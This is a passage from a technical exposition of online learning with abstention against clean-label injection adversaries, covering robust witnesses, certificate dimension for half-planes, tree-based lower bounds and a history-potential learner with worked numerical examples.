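Goel and colleagues state a smaller bound in their theorem, of order √(pT log T), because they limit the attackable 0s to 2α in total instead of 2α per coordinate. They assume that an attackable example must be among the nearest in every coordinate, but an example whose pulse is in the normal range passes the test for pulse however many others there are. In two dimensions, α clean examples just beyond each of the four sides can all be attackable, for a total of 4α. The introduction to their paper gives the bound as p√(T log T), and Edelman and Goel obtain the same dependence on p by a different proof. A later learner, which works for all classes of finite VC dimension,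 does achieve a bound of order √(pT), but only against oblivious adversaries.

### Robust witnesses

The two learners above guess only when a mistake would teach them enough, and Edelman and Goel turned this principle into a general method.

The learner gives every set of j earlier examples a score between 0 and c. The score measures how much the version space leaves undecided about the set, and it can only fall as the version space shrinks. The potential is the sum of these scores. When a new example arrives with an open label, the learner computes how much each possible label would lower the potential. If the larger drop is at least α, the learner predicts the label that doesn't cause that drop, so a mistake would lower the potential by at least α. Otherwise it abstains.

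A set U of j examples is a robust witness for another example x if giving x the wrong label would either lower U's score by at least 1 or contradict U's own labels. This must hold whatever correctly labelled examples the adversary adds to the history. The method needs a score for which some number m exists such that any m correctly labelled examples include some x and a robust witness for it.

In the family tree, a single person can be a witness, with a score of 1 if their label is loose and 0 otherwise. Fay is a robust witness for Carl because if Carl had label 1, Fay's label would have to be 0, and the adversary can't prevent this without settling Carl's label first. Carl is not a robust witness for Fay, because once Bea is known to have label 1, Carl's label is settled and Fay's label no longer affects it. Any three people include a suitable pair, so m = 3 is enough.

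Each new example creates fewer than T^(j−1) new sets of j examples, each with a score of at most c. Over the whole game, the potential can rise by at most cT^j/j!, and each mistake lowers it by at least α, so the learner makes at most cT^j/(j!α) mistakes.

To bound the clean abstentions, suppose a set of clean examples contains n attackable ones. Any m of these attackable examples include an example and a robust witness for it. Counting these pairs shows that some example x has on the order of (n/m)^j witnesses. A wrong label for x would lower the score of each witness by at least 1, while the new sets that contain x would add at most about cT^(j−1) to the potential. The learner can abstain on x only if the net drop is below α, so n is at most of order m(α + cT^(j−1))^(1/j). By exchangeability, the expected number of clean abstentions is at most this bound times log T.

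The two bounds balance when α is about T^(j²/(j+1)), and the combined error is then of order T^(j/(j+1)), up to constants and logarithmic factors. The error grows like √T when witnesses contain one example, T^(2/3) when they contain two, and T^(4/5) when they contain four. Since the definition of a witness allows for all possible injections, these bounds also hold against adaptive adversaries.

### Inference dimension

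One source of witnesses is the inference dimension, which Kane, Lovett, Moran and Zhang introduced in 2017 for active learners that can ask how two points compare. It applies when each function in the class assigns label 1 wherever some real-valued function is at least 0. For a half-plane, the value can be the distance from its boundary, made negative on the side labelled 0. A comparison tells the learner which of two points has the larger value.

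A set of points infers the label of another point if the set's labels and all comparisons between its points leave only one possible label for the other point. The inference dimension is the smallest k such that, for every function in the class, any k points include one whose label the other k − 1 infer. For thresholds, where the value at x is x − a, the inference dimension is 3. Two points are not always enough, since 0.4 and 0.7 do not infer each other's labels when the boundary is at 0.6. But among any three points, two have the same label, and the one nearer the boundary infers the label of the other.

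In the injection game, nobody answers the learner's comparison questions, so Edelman and Goel count the possible answers instead. The score of a set U of k − 1 examples is the number of different combinations of labels and comparisons that functions in the version space can produce on it. If the target's labels and comparisons on U determine the label of x, then any function that gives x the wrong label must produce a different combination on U from the target's. A wrong label for x would therefore eliminate the target's combination and lower the score by at least 1, whatever else the history contains.

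The witnesses have k − 1 examples, so the combined error is of order kT^(1−1/k), up to logarithmic factors. This can be far from the best possible. For thresholds it gives T^(2/3), while the disagreement-based learner has an expected error of about 2 ln T. For half-planes, the inference dimension k is 5, which gives T^(4/5), with four examples in each witness and up to 2⁴ × 5! = 1,920 combinations allowed for in the score.

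### Certificates for half-planes

Most of this information is unnecessary, so Edelman and Goel define a more flexible measure, the certificate dimension. A certificate takes a function h from the class and k − 1 points, and it returns one of n possible values. The certificate dimension is k if, for some m and n, there is a certificate that lets us deduce the label of at least one point among any m examples labelled by h. The deduction uses only the labels of the other m − 1 examples and the certificate's value for h and some k − 1 of their points.

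This is less demanding than the inference dimension in two ways. Only some group of k among the m examples has to meet the condition, and all the other labels can help determine the label of x. For half-planes, k = 3 is enough, with m = 7 and n = 3. The certificate indicates which of two points lies deeper in the half-plane, meaning further from the boundary towards the side labelled 1, or that they are equally deep.

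For example, suppose the target gives label 1 to every point at height 1 or more. The history contains (0, 0) with label 0, and (−2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 5) with label 1. The next example is (2, 4), whose true label is 1. The earlier labels alone do not determine this label, because the half-plane of points with y ≥ 2x + 0.5 agrees with all of them but gives (2, 4) the label 0.

The two half-planes disagree about depth. In the target, (1, 3) is deeper than (−2, 2), because it is 2 units above the boundary instead of 1. In the other half-plane, (−2, 2) is much the deeper of the two. This is true of every half-plane that fits the history and gives (2, 4) the label 0, because (1, 3) is a weighted average of three other points:

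(1, 3) = ⅙ (−2, 2) + ⅔ (2, 4) + ⅙ (0, 0).

The depth of (1, 3) is the same weighted average of the three depths. If (2, 4) and (0, 0) both have label 0, their depths are negative, while the depth of (−2, 2) is at least 0, so the average is smaller than the depth of (−2, 2). Anyone who knew that (1, 3) was deeper than (−2, 2) would therefore know that (2, 4) has label 1.

The learner does not know which point is deeper, but it can count the possibilities consistent with the history. Before the new example, there are three: (1, 3) is deeper, (−2, 2) is deeper, or both are equally deep. All three would remain if (2, 4) had label 1, but label 0 would leave only the case where (−2, 2) is deeper, reducing the pair's score from 3 to 1. The pair is therefore a witness for (2, 4), and the learner predicts 1 if there are enough such pairs.

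This count must include only half-planes that give the two points in the pair their correct labels. The published score omits this condition, and the example fails without it. The half-plane above height 4.5 gives (2, 4) the label 0 and still has (1, 3) deeper than (−2, 2), but it mislabels both of those points. Adding the condition repairs the proof without changing the bound.

In general, any seven examples include four with the same label, say 1. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, its label is settled, because a half-plane that contains three points contains the whole triangle. Otherwise, the four are the corners of a quadrilateral. Let A be the corner that is least deep in the target, B the opposite corner, and s a known example with label 0. Let C be the remaining corner on the same side of the line AB as s. There are two main cases:

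- If C lies inside the triangle ABs, it is a weighted average of A, B and s. As in the example, the comparison between A and C then determines the label of B.
- If not, the segment from s to one of the points A, B and C crosses the segment between the other two. That point must have label 1. If it had label 0, its whole segment to s would have label 0, including the crossing point, which lies between two 1s.

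The argument needs a known example of each label, since the four points might all have label 0 instead. The learner obtains these with at most two mistakes by first predicting 1 and then repeating the only label it has seen until the other appears. After that, witnesses of two examples give a combined error of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Edelman and Goel had already announced this rate in *Optimal Lower Bounds and New Upper Bounds for Sequential Prediction with Abstention*, a 2025 workshop paper. The same method gives √T for rectangles, whose certificate dimension is 2.

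With the constants in the proof, the bound for half-planes falls below T, the error of a learner that always abstains, only once the game lasts a little over a million rounds. It was still the first sublinear guarantee for half-planes when the clean distribution is unknown, and it holds against adaptive adversaries. Blanchard and colleagues have since brought the error for linear classifiers close to √T against the same adversaries, including in three or more dimensions, where the inference dimension is infinite.

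## The price of not knowing the clean distribution

A learner that knows the clean distribution can keep its combined error to order log T. Without that knowledge, even the learners for classes of VC dimension 1 have an error of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can close this gap, because Edelman and Goel proved that there is a class of VC dimension 1 on which every learner that does not know the clean distribution has an expected combined error of at least order √T.

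Their example is hard because every guess about a new point carries a small risk and the clean rounds look exactly like the injected ones.

### A class on which every guess is risky

The points are the nodes of a tree in which every node above the bottom level has b children. Each function in the class gives label 1 to the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf and label 0 to all the others. As in the earlier family-tree example, the 1s form a path from the root, and the VC dimension is 1.

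Suppose the learner knows the target's path up to a node v, and the adversary has chosen the next step at random. Exactly one of v's b children then has label 1. The adversary presents a row of b examples, each drawn independently and uniformly from these children.

An example is uncertain if its node has not appeared before, the child with label 1 has not appeared either, and at least two children could still have that label. If s children could have it, each is equally likely to. A learner is therefore wrong with probability 1/s if it predicts 0 and 1 − 1/s if it predicts 1. Both probabilities are at least 1/b, since s is between 2 and b.

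A row contains many uncertain examples. The calculation in the paper by Blanchard and colleagues gives an expected number of almost exactly

1 − (1 − 1/b)^b + ½(b − 1)(1 − (1 − 2/b)^b),

which is about 0.43b when b is large. The first part is the probability that the child with label 1 appears at all. The rest counts the children with label 0 that appear before it does. For b = 100 the total is 43.6.

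A learner that answers 0 until it sees a 1 makes at most one mistake in a single row. But the adversary can continue down the path, using the children of the node that had label 1 as the next row. The learner can then infer which node that was, but not which of its children has label 1. Over L rows of 100 examples, this learner makes about 0.63L mistakes on average.

### Hiding the clean row

The learner could avoid these mistakes by abstaining on every uncertain example, and none of these abstentions would be penalized if the adversary had injected all the rows. The adversary therefore makes one row clean. Before the game, it picks one of the L rows at random and uses the uniform distribution over that row's b nodes as the clean distribution. Nature draws the examples in that row. For each other row, the adversary draws examples in the same way from that row's nodes and injects them.

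Whichever row is clean, the learner sees the same kind of stream, in which each row consists of b random children of a node on the path, with correct labels. Nothing in the stream gives any information about which row is clean. If the learner abstains N times in total, then on average one in L of those abstentions falls in the clean row, so

expected clean abstentions = (expected N) / L.

An abstention therefore costs 1/L on average, and a prediction on an uncertain example costs at least 1/b. If b and L are both √T, there are T rounds in total, and each uncertain example costs the learner at least 1/√T whatever it does. About 0.43T examples are uncertain, so the expected combined error is at least about 0.43√T. (Edelman and Goel use a rougher estimate of the number of uncertain examples, and their proof gives about 0.2√T.)

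With T = 10,000, the stream has 100 rows of 100 examples. A learner that abstains on every uncertain example makes no mistakes but has 43.6 expected clean abstentions. One that answers 0 on all of them has no clean abstentions but makes about 63 mistakes. Mixing the two strategies does not help, and no learner can get its expected combined error noticeably below 43.6.

A learner that knew the clean distribution could keep its combined error on this stream to at most 1. The distribution is uniform over the 100 nodes of the clean row, so the learner could recognize every example from that row. It could answer 0 there until it saw a 1, and abstain on uncertain examples everywhere else. A single example known to be clean would also be enough here, because the other nodes in its row have the same parent.

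### Trading mistakes for clean abstentions

The adversary can use rows of length √T against a learner designed to minimize its total error. It can change the row length against a learner that allows many mistakes to avoid clean abstentions, or the reverse.

For example, suppose T is a million and the learner must keep its expected clean abstentions to 100. The adversary uses 2,000 rows of 500 examples. The learner does not know which row is clean, so it can abstain at most 100 times per row on average, or 200,000 times in total. The stream contains about 433,000 uncertain examples, so the learner must guess on at least 233,000 of them. Each guess is wrong with probability at least 1/500, so the learner makes at least 466 mistakes in expectation.

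In general, if the learner has at most A expected clean abstentions, it abstains at most AL times in total. Its expected number of mistakes is therefore at least

(0.43bL − AL) / b = L(0.43 − A/b).

The adversary makes b a few times larger than A, so the learner must guess on a fixed fraction of the uncertain examples. There are L = T/b rows, and the learner therefore makes at least a constant times T/A mistakes. The product of mistakes and clean abstentions is thus at least of order T, so a learner near this limit cannot halve one without roughly doubling the other.

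Yu and Blanchard proved a trade-off of this form in a paper presented at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. They also use paths in a tree, but their adversary builds its stream recursively. For every α between 0 and 1 and every learner, some adversary forces either

T^α/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 expected clean abstentions.

The case α = 1/2 is credited to an earlier version of Edelman and Goel's work. The 2023 learner for VC dimension 1 achieves this trade-off up to constants and a factor of log T, so no learner can do much better on the hardest classes of that dimension.

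### Several trees at once

Blanchard and colleagues extended the lower bound to every VC dimension d by using d separate trees. Each function in the new class chooses a path in each tree independently, so the class shatters sets with one node from each tree but no larger sets. Each row draws its examples from the children of d path nodes, one in each tree. The same row must be clean in every tree because the game has only one clean distribution.

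With four trees and T = 10,000, the adversary can use 50 rows of 200 examples, drawn from 50 children in each tree. Each row contains four nodes with label 1 instead of one, so guessing is riskier than in a single tree with rows of the same length. A learner that abstains on every uncertain example has about 87 expected clean abstentions, and one that always answers 0 on them makes about 127 mistakes, both twice as many as with one tree. In general, d trees multiply the combined error by √d, as long as each node still has many children.

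The theorem allows the learner any whole number A of expected clean abstentions from 1 to T/32. Against some adversary, the learner either exceeds A or makes at least

(1/1024) × min{dT/A, T}

expected mistakes. If d is larger than A, the adversary uses only A trees, and extra points that never appear in the stream bring the VC dimension up to d. The learner then makes a number of mistakes proportional to T. Setting A to about √(dT) gives a combined error of at least √(dT)/1024 whenever T is at least 1,024 times d. Blanchard and colleagues also have a learner that matches this order against oblivious adversaries.

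### How large the gap is in numbers

The three published bounds have very different constants. For VC dimension 1, the table compares them with the upper bound for the weighted-potential learner, which knows the clean distribution.

| Bound | T = 1 million | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown distribution, combined error of at least 0.2√T | 200 | 2,000 |
| Unknown distribution, at least √T/32 mistakes or √T/2 clean abstentions | 31 mistakes or 500 clean abstentions | 312 mistakes or 5,000 clean abstentions |
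| Unknown distribution, combined error of at least √(dT)/1024 | 1 | 10 |
| Known distribution, upper bound | 48 mistakes and 2 clean abstentions | 64 mistakes and 2 clean abstentions |

At 100 million rounds, Yu and Blanchard's trade-off with α = 1/2 clearly separates the two cases. A learner that doesn't know the distribution must make about 312 mistakes or 5,000 clean abstentions, while 64 mistakes and two clean abstentions are enough for a learner that knows it. At a million rounds, the bounds don't show a difference because of their constants. The theorem doesn't rule out a learner that makes 31 mistakes and few clean abstentions without knowing the distribution, and the guarantee for the learner that knows it allows 48 mistakes.

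α = 1/2 is a poor choice for this comparison because it hides the difference. With α = 0.534, the same theorem implies that a learner without the distribution must incur about 50 mistakes or 312 clean abstentions over a million rounds, which is more than the learner with the distribution needs. If both learners are allowed only two expected clean abstentions, the one without the distribution must make about 7,800 mistakes in a million rounds, while the one with it makes at most 48.

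The lower bound for general d has the weakest constant. For d = 1, √(dT)/1024 exceeds the upper bound for a known distribution only after about seven billion rounds. This is partly because the proof counts only b/8 uncertain examples per tree in each row, when there are about 0.43b. The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the error must grow with d.

### What the adversary needs

An oblivious adversary is enough for all of these results. In the hidden-row construction, it can choose the path, the clean row and every injected example before the game starts. The calculation averages over these random choices, so for any given learner, some fixed choice is at least as bad as the average. An adaptive adversary could do the same, so the lower bounds apply to it too.

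The learner gets full feedback and may use unlimited computing power. It may also know the class, the horizon and the adversary's whole method. The bounds still hold under censored feedback, because the learner would then have less information.

In the 10,000-round example, the adversary injects 99 per cent of the examples, but the same scheme also works in the mostly clean streams that Edelman and Goel have in mind. The adversary could run it in the first 10,000 rounds of a million and leave the rest clean. The learner could tell from the later rounds which row had been clean, but its expected combined error would already be about 43. By the same reasoning, K injected examples are enough to force an error of about 0.43√K, however many clean rounds follow.

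The adversary must choose a new clean distribution for each horizon. The distribution covers 100 nodes when T = 10,000 and 1,000 nodes when T = 1,000,000. The result therefore does not show that the error keeps growing like √T on a fixed clean distribution. On a fixed set of 100 nodes, a learner that predicts only when the label is certain has at most 100 clean abstentions, however long the game lasts, because after that many it has seen every node's label.

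### Which classes are hard

The lower bounds show that some class of each VC dimension is hard, but they do not apply to every class of that dimension. Thresholds, which have VC dimension 1, are a counterexample. Over 100 million rounds, the disagreement-based learner has an expected combined error of only about 37 on thresholds, even though it does not know the clean distribution. On the tree class, which also has VC dimension 1, every learner's expected combined error is at least about 4,300 over the same number of rounds.

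The tree for the hard class must be deep and have many branches. The tree for thresholds is a single line when the reference boundary is at the right-hand end of the interval, so the next node on the path has no siblings among which the adversary can hide it. For functions that are 1 at exactly one point, the tree has many branches but only one level below the root, so the adversary has no second row to present.

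The difficulty also arises in classes not built for the purpose, such as axis-aligned rectangles, for which Yu and Blanchard also consider their trade-off tight. In two dimensions, a drawing of the tree shows why the lower bound applies. Each node's children lie just above and to the right of it, along a diagonal that slopes down to the right. Each child has a small square for its own descendants, too small to reach the coordinates of its siblings. A rectangle with its lower left corner at the lower left of the whole drawing and its upper right corner at a leaf then contains the nodes on the path to that leaf and no others. So the class of rectangles includes all the functions the adversary needs.

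This drawing requires extremely precise coordinates. For T = 10,000, it has 100 levels, and each level divides a square into about 100 parts along each side, so the squares near the bottom are about 10⁻²⁰⁰ times as wide as the one at the top. The adversary could not carry out this attack if the coordinates were temperatures and pulse rates recorded to one decimal place.

Edelman and Goel conclude that the VC dimension alone does not determine whether a learner can achieve an error close to that on purely random data without knowing the clean distribution. This is possible for thresholds, but not for the tree class or rectangles in the plane.

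## A learner for every class of finite VC dimension

The learners for trees, rectangles and half-planes each rely on the geometry of one kind of class. Blanchard and colleagues found a single learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension d without knowing the clean distribution. With full feedback and an oblivious adversary, its combined error is at most of order √(dT), which matches the lower bound from the construction with several trees. Yu and Blanchard had earlier proved a bound of order T^(3/4) in the same setting.

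The new learner adapts the weighted potential used when the clean distribution is known. That potential combines shattering probabilities, which the learner cannot calculate without knowing the distribution. It therefore needs a substitute that it can compute from past examples, most of which may be injected.

### Holding out past examples

Goel and colleagues suggested a substitute in 2023. To estimate the probability that the version space shatters k fresh clean examples, the learner holds out k of its n past examples, keeps the functions that fit the other n − k labels, and checks whether these functions shatter the held-out examples. It repeats this for every choice of k examples and uses the fraction of choices that are shattered as its estimate.

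Call a set of past examples unsettled if it passes this check, which means that the labels of all the other examples leave every labelling of the set possible. The estimate is then

(number of unsettled sets of size k) / (number of all sets of size k).

For example, suppose the class is all intervals in [0, 1] and the history is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. Each single example is unsettled, because without its own label it could be inside or outside the target interval. Four of the six pairs are unsettled, those with one example from {0.2, 0.4} and one from {0.6, 0.8}. The pair {0.2, 0.4} is not, because an interval that contains 0.2 and 0.6 must also contain 0.4. The estimates are therefore 1 for k = 1 and 2/3 for k = 2.

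If all the examples are clean draws, the estimate is unbiased, because any k of them are equivalent to fresh draws for a learner that has seen only the rest. It could also be precise enough for the level-by-level learner, which has to recognize shattering probabilities as small as T^(−k), because a history of n examples contains on the order of n^k sets of size k. Goel and colleagues pointed out both advantages, but they did not see how to analyse the estimate once an adversary could add examples to the history.

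### How duplicates distort the average

Suppose the adversary now injects 0.5 ninety-six times with its correct label, 1. The history now has 100 examples, but the version space is unchanged because the labels of 0.4 and 0.6 had already determined the label of 0.5. If the clean distribution is uniform, a clean example still has an open label with probability 0.4, and the version space shatters two clean examples with probability 0.08.

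None of the copies is unsettled, because the other copies fix its label. The same four single examples and four pairs are still unsettled, but now out of 100 examples and 4,950 pairs. The estimates therefore fall to 0.04 and about 0.0008, which are 10 and 100 times too small. The adversary can push both estimates as close to zero as it likes by adding more copies.

Blanchard and colleagues use duplicates of this kind to explain why no average over the history can replace a shattering probability. The adversary can inflate the average's denominator without giving the learner any information.

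### Adding up the unsettled sets

Their remedy is to keep the unsettled sets and drop the average. The history potential is

Θ(S) = the sum of β^|U| over all unsettled sets U in the history S,

where |U| is the number of examples in U and β is a small positive number that the learner chooses in advance. The empty set always counts and contributes 1. No unsettled set has more than d examples, because the class would have to shatter it.

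In the interval example, the potential is 1 + 4β + 4β² both before and after the 96 injections. It reflects only which of the learner's past examples still have labels that the others do not determine, and it does not describe the clean distribution.

On each round, the learner applies the same test as the learner for a known clean distribution, except that P₀ and P₁ are now the potentials of the history after adding the new example with label 0 and label 1, respectively. If both potentials are greater than ¾ Θ(S), the learner abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger potential.

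If one label contradicts the history, no set is unsettled under that label and its potential is zero. The learner then predicts the other label, which must be correct.

The weight β is much smaller here than in the earlier potential, where β = T was a good choice. There are roughly n^k/k! sets of size k, and the number of unsettled ones is the total multiplied by the hold-out estimate. On clean data, the history potential therefore resembles the earlier one with a weight of about βn. With β = 0.01 and n = 10,000 past examples, that weight is 100.

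Blanchard and colleagues adapt Edelman and Goel's witness method, but they use sets of all sizes up to d and require each mistake to reduce the potential by a fixed fraction instead of a fixed amount. Their learner needs no witnesses or certificates, so it applies to classes where none are known.

### What the learner does on simple classes

For thresholds, only two past examples can be unsettled, the nearest one on each side of the boundary, and no pair of examples can be. The potential is therefore at most 1 + 2β. Suppose a new example lands between these two. Whether its label is 0 or 1, it replaces the nearest example with that label and is itself unsettled, so the potential does not fall. The potential may even rise if the adversary has repeated one of the old examples, which settles that example. Both P₀ and P₁ are therefore at least Θ(S), and the learner abstains.

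It therefore abstains on every example with an open label, whatever the value of β, just as the disagreement-based learner does. It makes no mistakes and abstains on about 2 ln T clean examples in expectation. The learner that knows the clean distribution would guess in a wide gap, because a mistake there would rule out a large share of future clean examples. A learner that can count only past examples would measure no gain from guessing there, because the gap contains no past examples.

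On functions that are 1 at exactly one point of [0, 1], the same rule leads to very different behaviour. Suppose the learner has seen n different points, all with label 0. Each of them could have been the special point, so all n are unsettled, but no pair is, since two points cannot both have label 1. The potential is 1 + nβ. If the next new point has label 1, it settles all the others and leaves a potential of 1 + β. The learner abstains as long as

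1 + β > ¾(1 + nβ).

With β = 0.01, this is true for n up to 34. The learner abstains on the first 35 different points and then predicts 0 on every new one. It makes one mistake, on the special point, if that point arrives after the first 35, and no mistakes otherwise.

On the class of all intervals, the learner combines both behaviours. With β = 0.01, it starts predicting 0 after seeing about 38 different points labelled 0. Once it has seen a 1, perhaps after wrongly predicting 0, it treats the two ends of the interval like two thresholds and abstains whenever the earlier examples don't determine the label. Over 10,000 rounds with a uniform clean distribution, it makes at most one mistake and is expected to abstain on fewer than 80 clean examples.

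### Counting mistakes

The history potential can rise as well as fall, unlike the potential for a known distribution. It starts at 1, when the history is empty, and never drops below 1. Two facts limit the number of mistakes.

First, adding an example multiplies the potential by at most 1 + β. If an unsettled set in the longer history leaves out the new example, it was also unsettled before, because the longer history only imposes one more label. Such sets contribute at most Θ(S) in total. If an unsettled set includes the new example, removing that example leaves a set that was unsettled before and had 1/β times the weight, so these sets contribute at most βΘ(S) in total.

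Second, a mistake multiplies the potential by at most 3/4, for the same reason as when the clean distribution is known. After T rounds with M mistakes,

1 ≤ (3/4)^M (1 + β)^(T − M),

and therefore

M ≤ T ln(1 + β) / ln(4(1 + β)/3).

For small β, this bound is about 3.5βT. It holds against every adversary, including an adaptive one, as long as the labels are correct. With β = 0.01, the potential must grow at its fastest possible rate for about 29 rounds to make up for one mistake, so the learner makes at most about 334 mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

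The learner makes only one mistake on the single-point class, far below this limit, but on some classes it comes close. On the paths in a tree from the previous section, an adversary can present 35 children of the root with label 0 and then the child with label 1. The learner abstains 35 times and then makes a mistake. The adversary continues with the children of the node labelled 1, and from then on every 35 examples produce another mistake. This produces 285 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, so the limit of 334 for classes of VC dimension 1 could not be much lower.

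### Few examples would cause an abstention if they came last

The bound on clean abstentions starts from a count of the bad examples in a complete history S. An example i is bad if the learner would abstain on it were it removed from S and presented again after all the others. The number of bad examples in any history has a limit that does not depend on the history's length.

Let S − i be the history without example i, and let P₀ and P₁ be the potentials after i returns with label 0 or 1. Define

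Wᵢ = the sum of β^(|U| − 1) over all unsettled sets U in S that contain i.

For any set I of other examples, the inequality from the known-distribution proof carries over, with unsettled sets in place of shattered ones. Multiplying by β^|I| and adding up over all I gives Θ(S − i) + Wᵢ as a limit on what the sets without i contribute to P₀ + P₁. The unsettled sets that contain i are the same whichever label i has, and they contribute βWᵢ to each potential. Hence

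P₀ + P₁ ≤ Θ(S − i) + (1 + 2β)Wᵢ.

If i is bad, the left side is greater than 1.5 Θ(S − i), so Wᵢ must be greater than Θ(S − i)/(2(1 + 2β)). By the growth limit, Θ(S − i) is at least Θ(S)/(1 + β). Every bad example therefore has

Wᵢ > Θ(S) / (2(1 + 2β)(1 + β)).

Only a few examples can have such a large Wᵢ. When all the Wᵢ are added together, each unsettled set U appears once for each of its members, and it has at most d members. The sum is therefore at most (d/β)Θ(S). Dividing this by the minimum for a bad example shows that the number of bad examples is at most

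2d(1 + 2β)(1 + β)/β.

With d = 1 and β = 0.01, no history contains more than 206 bad examples, even if it has a million examples. Among the worked classes, thresholds never have more than two bad examples, and the single-point class has at most 35 when no point repeats.

### From few bad examples to few clean abstentions

In the i-th clean round, the learner's decision does not depend on the order of its history, because the potential counts sets regardless of when their members arrived. We can therefore rearrange the history to put the injected examples before the clean ones. The learner abstains on the i-th clean example exactly when the last example in this arrangement is bad.

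The clean examples are exchangeable, so each of the i clean examples is equally likely to be the last. At most 2d(1 + 2β)(1 + β)/β of them are bad in any order, so the probability of an abstention is at most this number divided by i. Summing over the clean rounds gives an expected number of clean abstentions of order (d/β) log T.

For d = 1, β = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the bound stated by Blanchard and colleagues is about 2,017. It allows probabilities above 1 in the first 206 clean rounds, and capping them at 1 reduces the total to about 1,006.

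Half-planes are a larger class, with d = 3. Over a million rounds, with β = √(d/T), or about 0.0017, the learner makes at most about 6,000 mistakes and, with the same cap, about 23,000 expected clean abstentions. That is less than 3 per cent of the rounds. Edelman and Goel's certificate method has a guarantee that also covers adaptive adversaries, but its bound for half-planes only starts to be useful at about a million rounds.

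### Giving older examples more weight

The factor log T comes from the later clean rounds, because the probabilities fall only like 1/i. Blanchard and colleagues remove it by making the weight of an example depend on its age. An example that arrived a rounds ago has the weight

β(1 + aβ/d),

and an unsettled set contributes the product of its members' weights. With d = 1 and β = 0.01, an example starts with a weight of 0.01. The weight doubles after 100 rounds and reaches 1 after 9,900. The rule for predicting and abstaining stays the same.

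A mistake that settles old examples now lowers the potential more than one that settles recent examples, so the learner guesses more readily when it has old uncertainties to resolve. In the single-point game, if different points arrive in consecutive rounds, it starts predicting after 31 of them instead of 35. Blanchard and colleagues explain that once the learner has resolved its old uncertainties, it should abstain mainly because the adversary has substantially changed the kind of examples that arrive.

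The proof of the mistake bound needs only one change. In each round, every old weight grows by a factor of at most 1 + β/d, so the weight of a set with at most d members grows by at most (1 + β/d)^d, which is less than e^β. The new example adds another factor of at most 1 + β. The potential can therefore grow by a factor of e^(2β) per round instead of 1 + β, and the number of mistakes is at most

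2βT / (ln(4/3) + 2β).

For β = 0.01 and T = 10,000 this is about 650, nearly twice the bound for the simpler potential.

The argument for clean abstentions is harder because the order of the history now matters. If the learner abstains on the i-th clean example, e, and β is at most 1/4, then the sets that are unsettled together with e have a total weight, excluding e's own weight, of at least a tenth of the total weight of the unsettled sets without e. Exchanging e with an earlier clean example makes e older and raises its weight, while the other example becomes the newest and loses weight.

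Then draw an unsettled set at random, with probability proportional to its weight. After most of these exchanges, the set contains e with probability at least on the order of e's new weight, or at least some constant if that weight is above 1. A set has at most d members, so these probabilities sum to at most d over all clean examples in any one order. Too many orders that end in an abstention would break this limit. The chance of an abstention is therefore at most on the order of d/(i × w), where w is the average weight e gets from the exchanges, counting weights above 1 as 1.

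With equal weights, w is β, which gives the earlier probability of order d/(βi). With age-dependent weights, w is at least of order β²i/d until it reaches a constant, and the probability becomes at most of order

(d/(βi))² + d/i.

The squared terms add up to only about d/β once i is larger than d/β, and before that each probability is at most 1. The d/i terms add a logarithm, but without the large factor 1/β. The expected number of clean abstentions is therefore at most a constant times

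d/β + d log(1 + βT/d).

Blanchard and colleagues do not give a value for this constant, so the simpler potential, whose constants are explicit, may give a better guarantee for a particular horizon. If the aim is a low combined error, the simpler potential is also worse by less than a full log factor, because multiplying β by √(log T) makes both counts of order √(dT log T).

### The trade-off between the two counts

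Mistakes grow in proportion to β and clean abstentions in proportion to 1/β. Setting β = T^(α − 1), for any fixed α from 0 up to but not including 1, gives

O(T^α) mistakes and O(dT^(1 − α)) expected clean abstentions.

The constant in the mistake bound is at most about 7. At α = 0, the learner makes a bounded number of mistakes, but the bound on its clean abstentions is no better than the bound for a learner that always abstains. At α = 1/2, it makes at most about 7√T mistakes and on the order of d√T clean abstentions.

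To minimize the sum, the learner should set β = √(d/T), which is small enough for the theorem when T is at least 16d. Both counts are then of order √(dT). For any β small enough for the theorem, the product of the two bounds is of order dT as long as the logarithmic term is small, which is consistent with the lower bound.

### Where the proof needs an oblivious adversary

The mistake bound and the limit on bad examples hold for every history. The proof uses obliviousness only when it divides the number of bad examples by i. That step compares different orders of the clean examples with the injections held fixed. Swapping two clean examples does not change an oblivious adversary's injections, but it might change an adaptive adversary's, and then there is no common history in which to count.

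A simple attack, which Blanchard and colleagues do not describe, shows that the learner itself can fail here. The attack uses the single-point class with a uniform clean distribution. The adversary lets a clean example through on every odd round and injects a copy of it on the next round. All labels are 0. Just before each clean example arrives, every past example has a duplicate, so nothing is unsettled and the potential is 1. The new example is unsettled under either label, so P₀ and P₁ are both 1 + β and the learner abstains. In 10,000 rounds it abstains on all 5,000 clean examples, and weighting the examples by age makes no difference.

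In this attack, only the newest clean example in the history is bad, because the others have copies that determine their labels. The number of bad examples is as low as the theorem guarantees, but the bad example is always the last one, whereas under exchangeability it would be last with probability only 1/i. An oblivious adversary cannot arrange this, because it would have to know the values of the clean draws before choosing the copies.

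The 2023 learner for classes of VC dimension 1 withstands the same attack because copies of examples labelled 0 do not change its count. Its proof covers every possible injection. The new proof covers only the injections actually in the history, and this weaker requirement makes a result for all classes possible.

### Clean examples in random order

The guarantees also hold when the adversary picks the clean examples, because the proof requires only that each of the first i clean examples is equally likely to arrive last. The adversary must fix these examples, the target and all its injections before nature shuffles the clean examples across the clean rounds.

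Draws from a shuffled collection are dependent. If a clinic sees each of its 1,000 listed patients once in random order, the first 999 determine the last. The learner that knows the clean distribution has no guarantee in this setting, because its proof relies on independent draws.

The random order is essential, however. On thresholds with the boundary at 0.6, suppose the clean examples approach the boundary from above, each closer than the last. Every label is open when its example arrives, and the learner abstains every time. If the same examples arrive in random order, it abstains on only about ln T of them, because they all lie on the same side of the boundary. A clinic that sees different illnesses in winter and summer would not meet the condition either if the learner received its cases in date order.

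Knowing the collection in advance does not let the adversary carry out the copying attack. It can inject a copy of every clean example, but it cannot ensure that each copy arrives right after its original. If a copy arrives first, it determines the original's label, so the learner answers correctly.

### The cost of computing the potential

The obvious way to compute the potential is to try every labelling of every set of up to d past examples. For half-planes and a history of 10,000 examples, there are about 170 billion sets of three, with eight labellings each, so a single round takes more than a trillion checks. For d = 10 with the same history, there are about 3 × 10³³ sets of ten. As with the earlier potential, Blanchard and colleagues expect the running time to typically be exponential in d. They present all their learners as results about how few errors are possible, not as practical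 algorithms.

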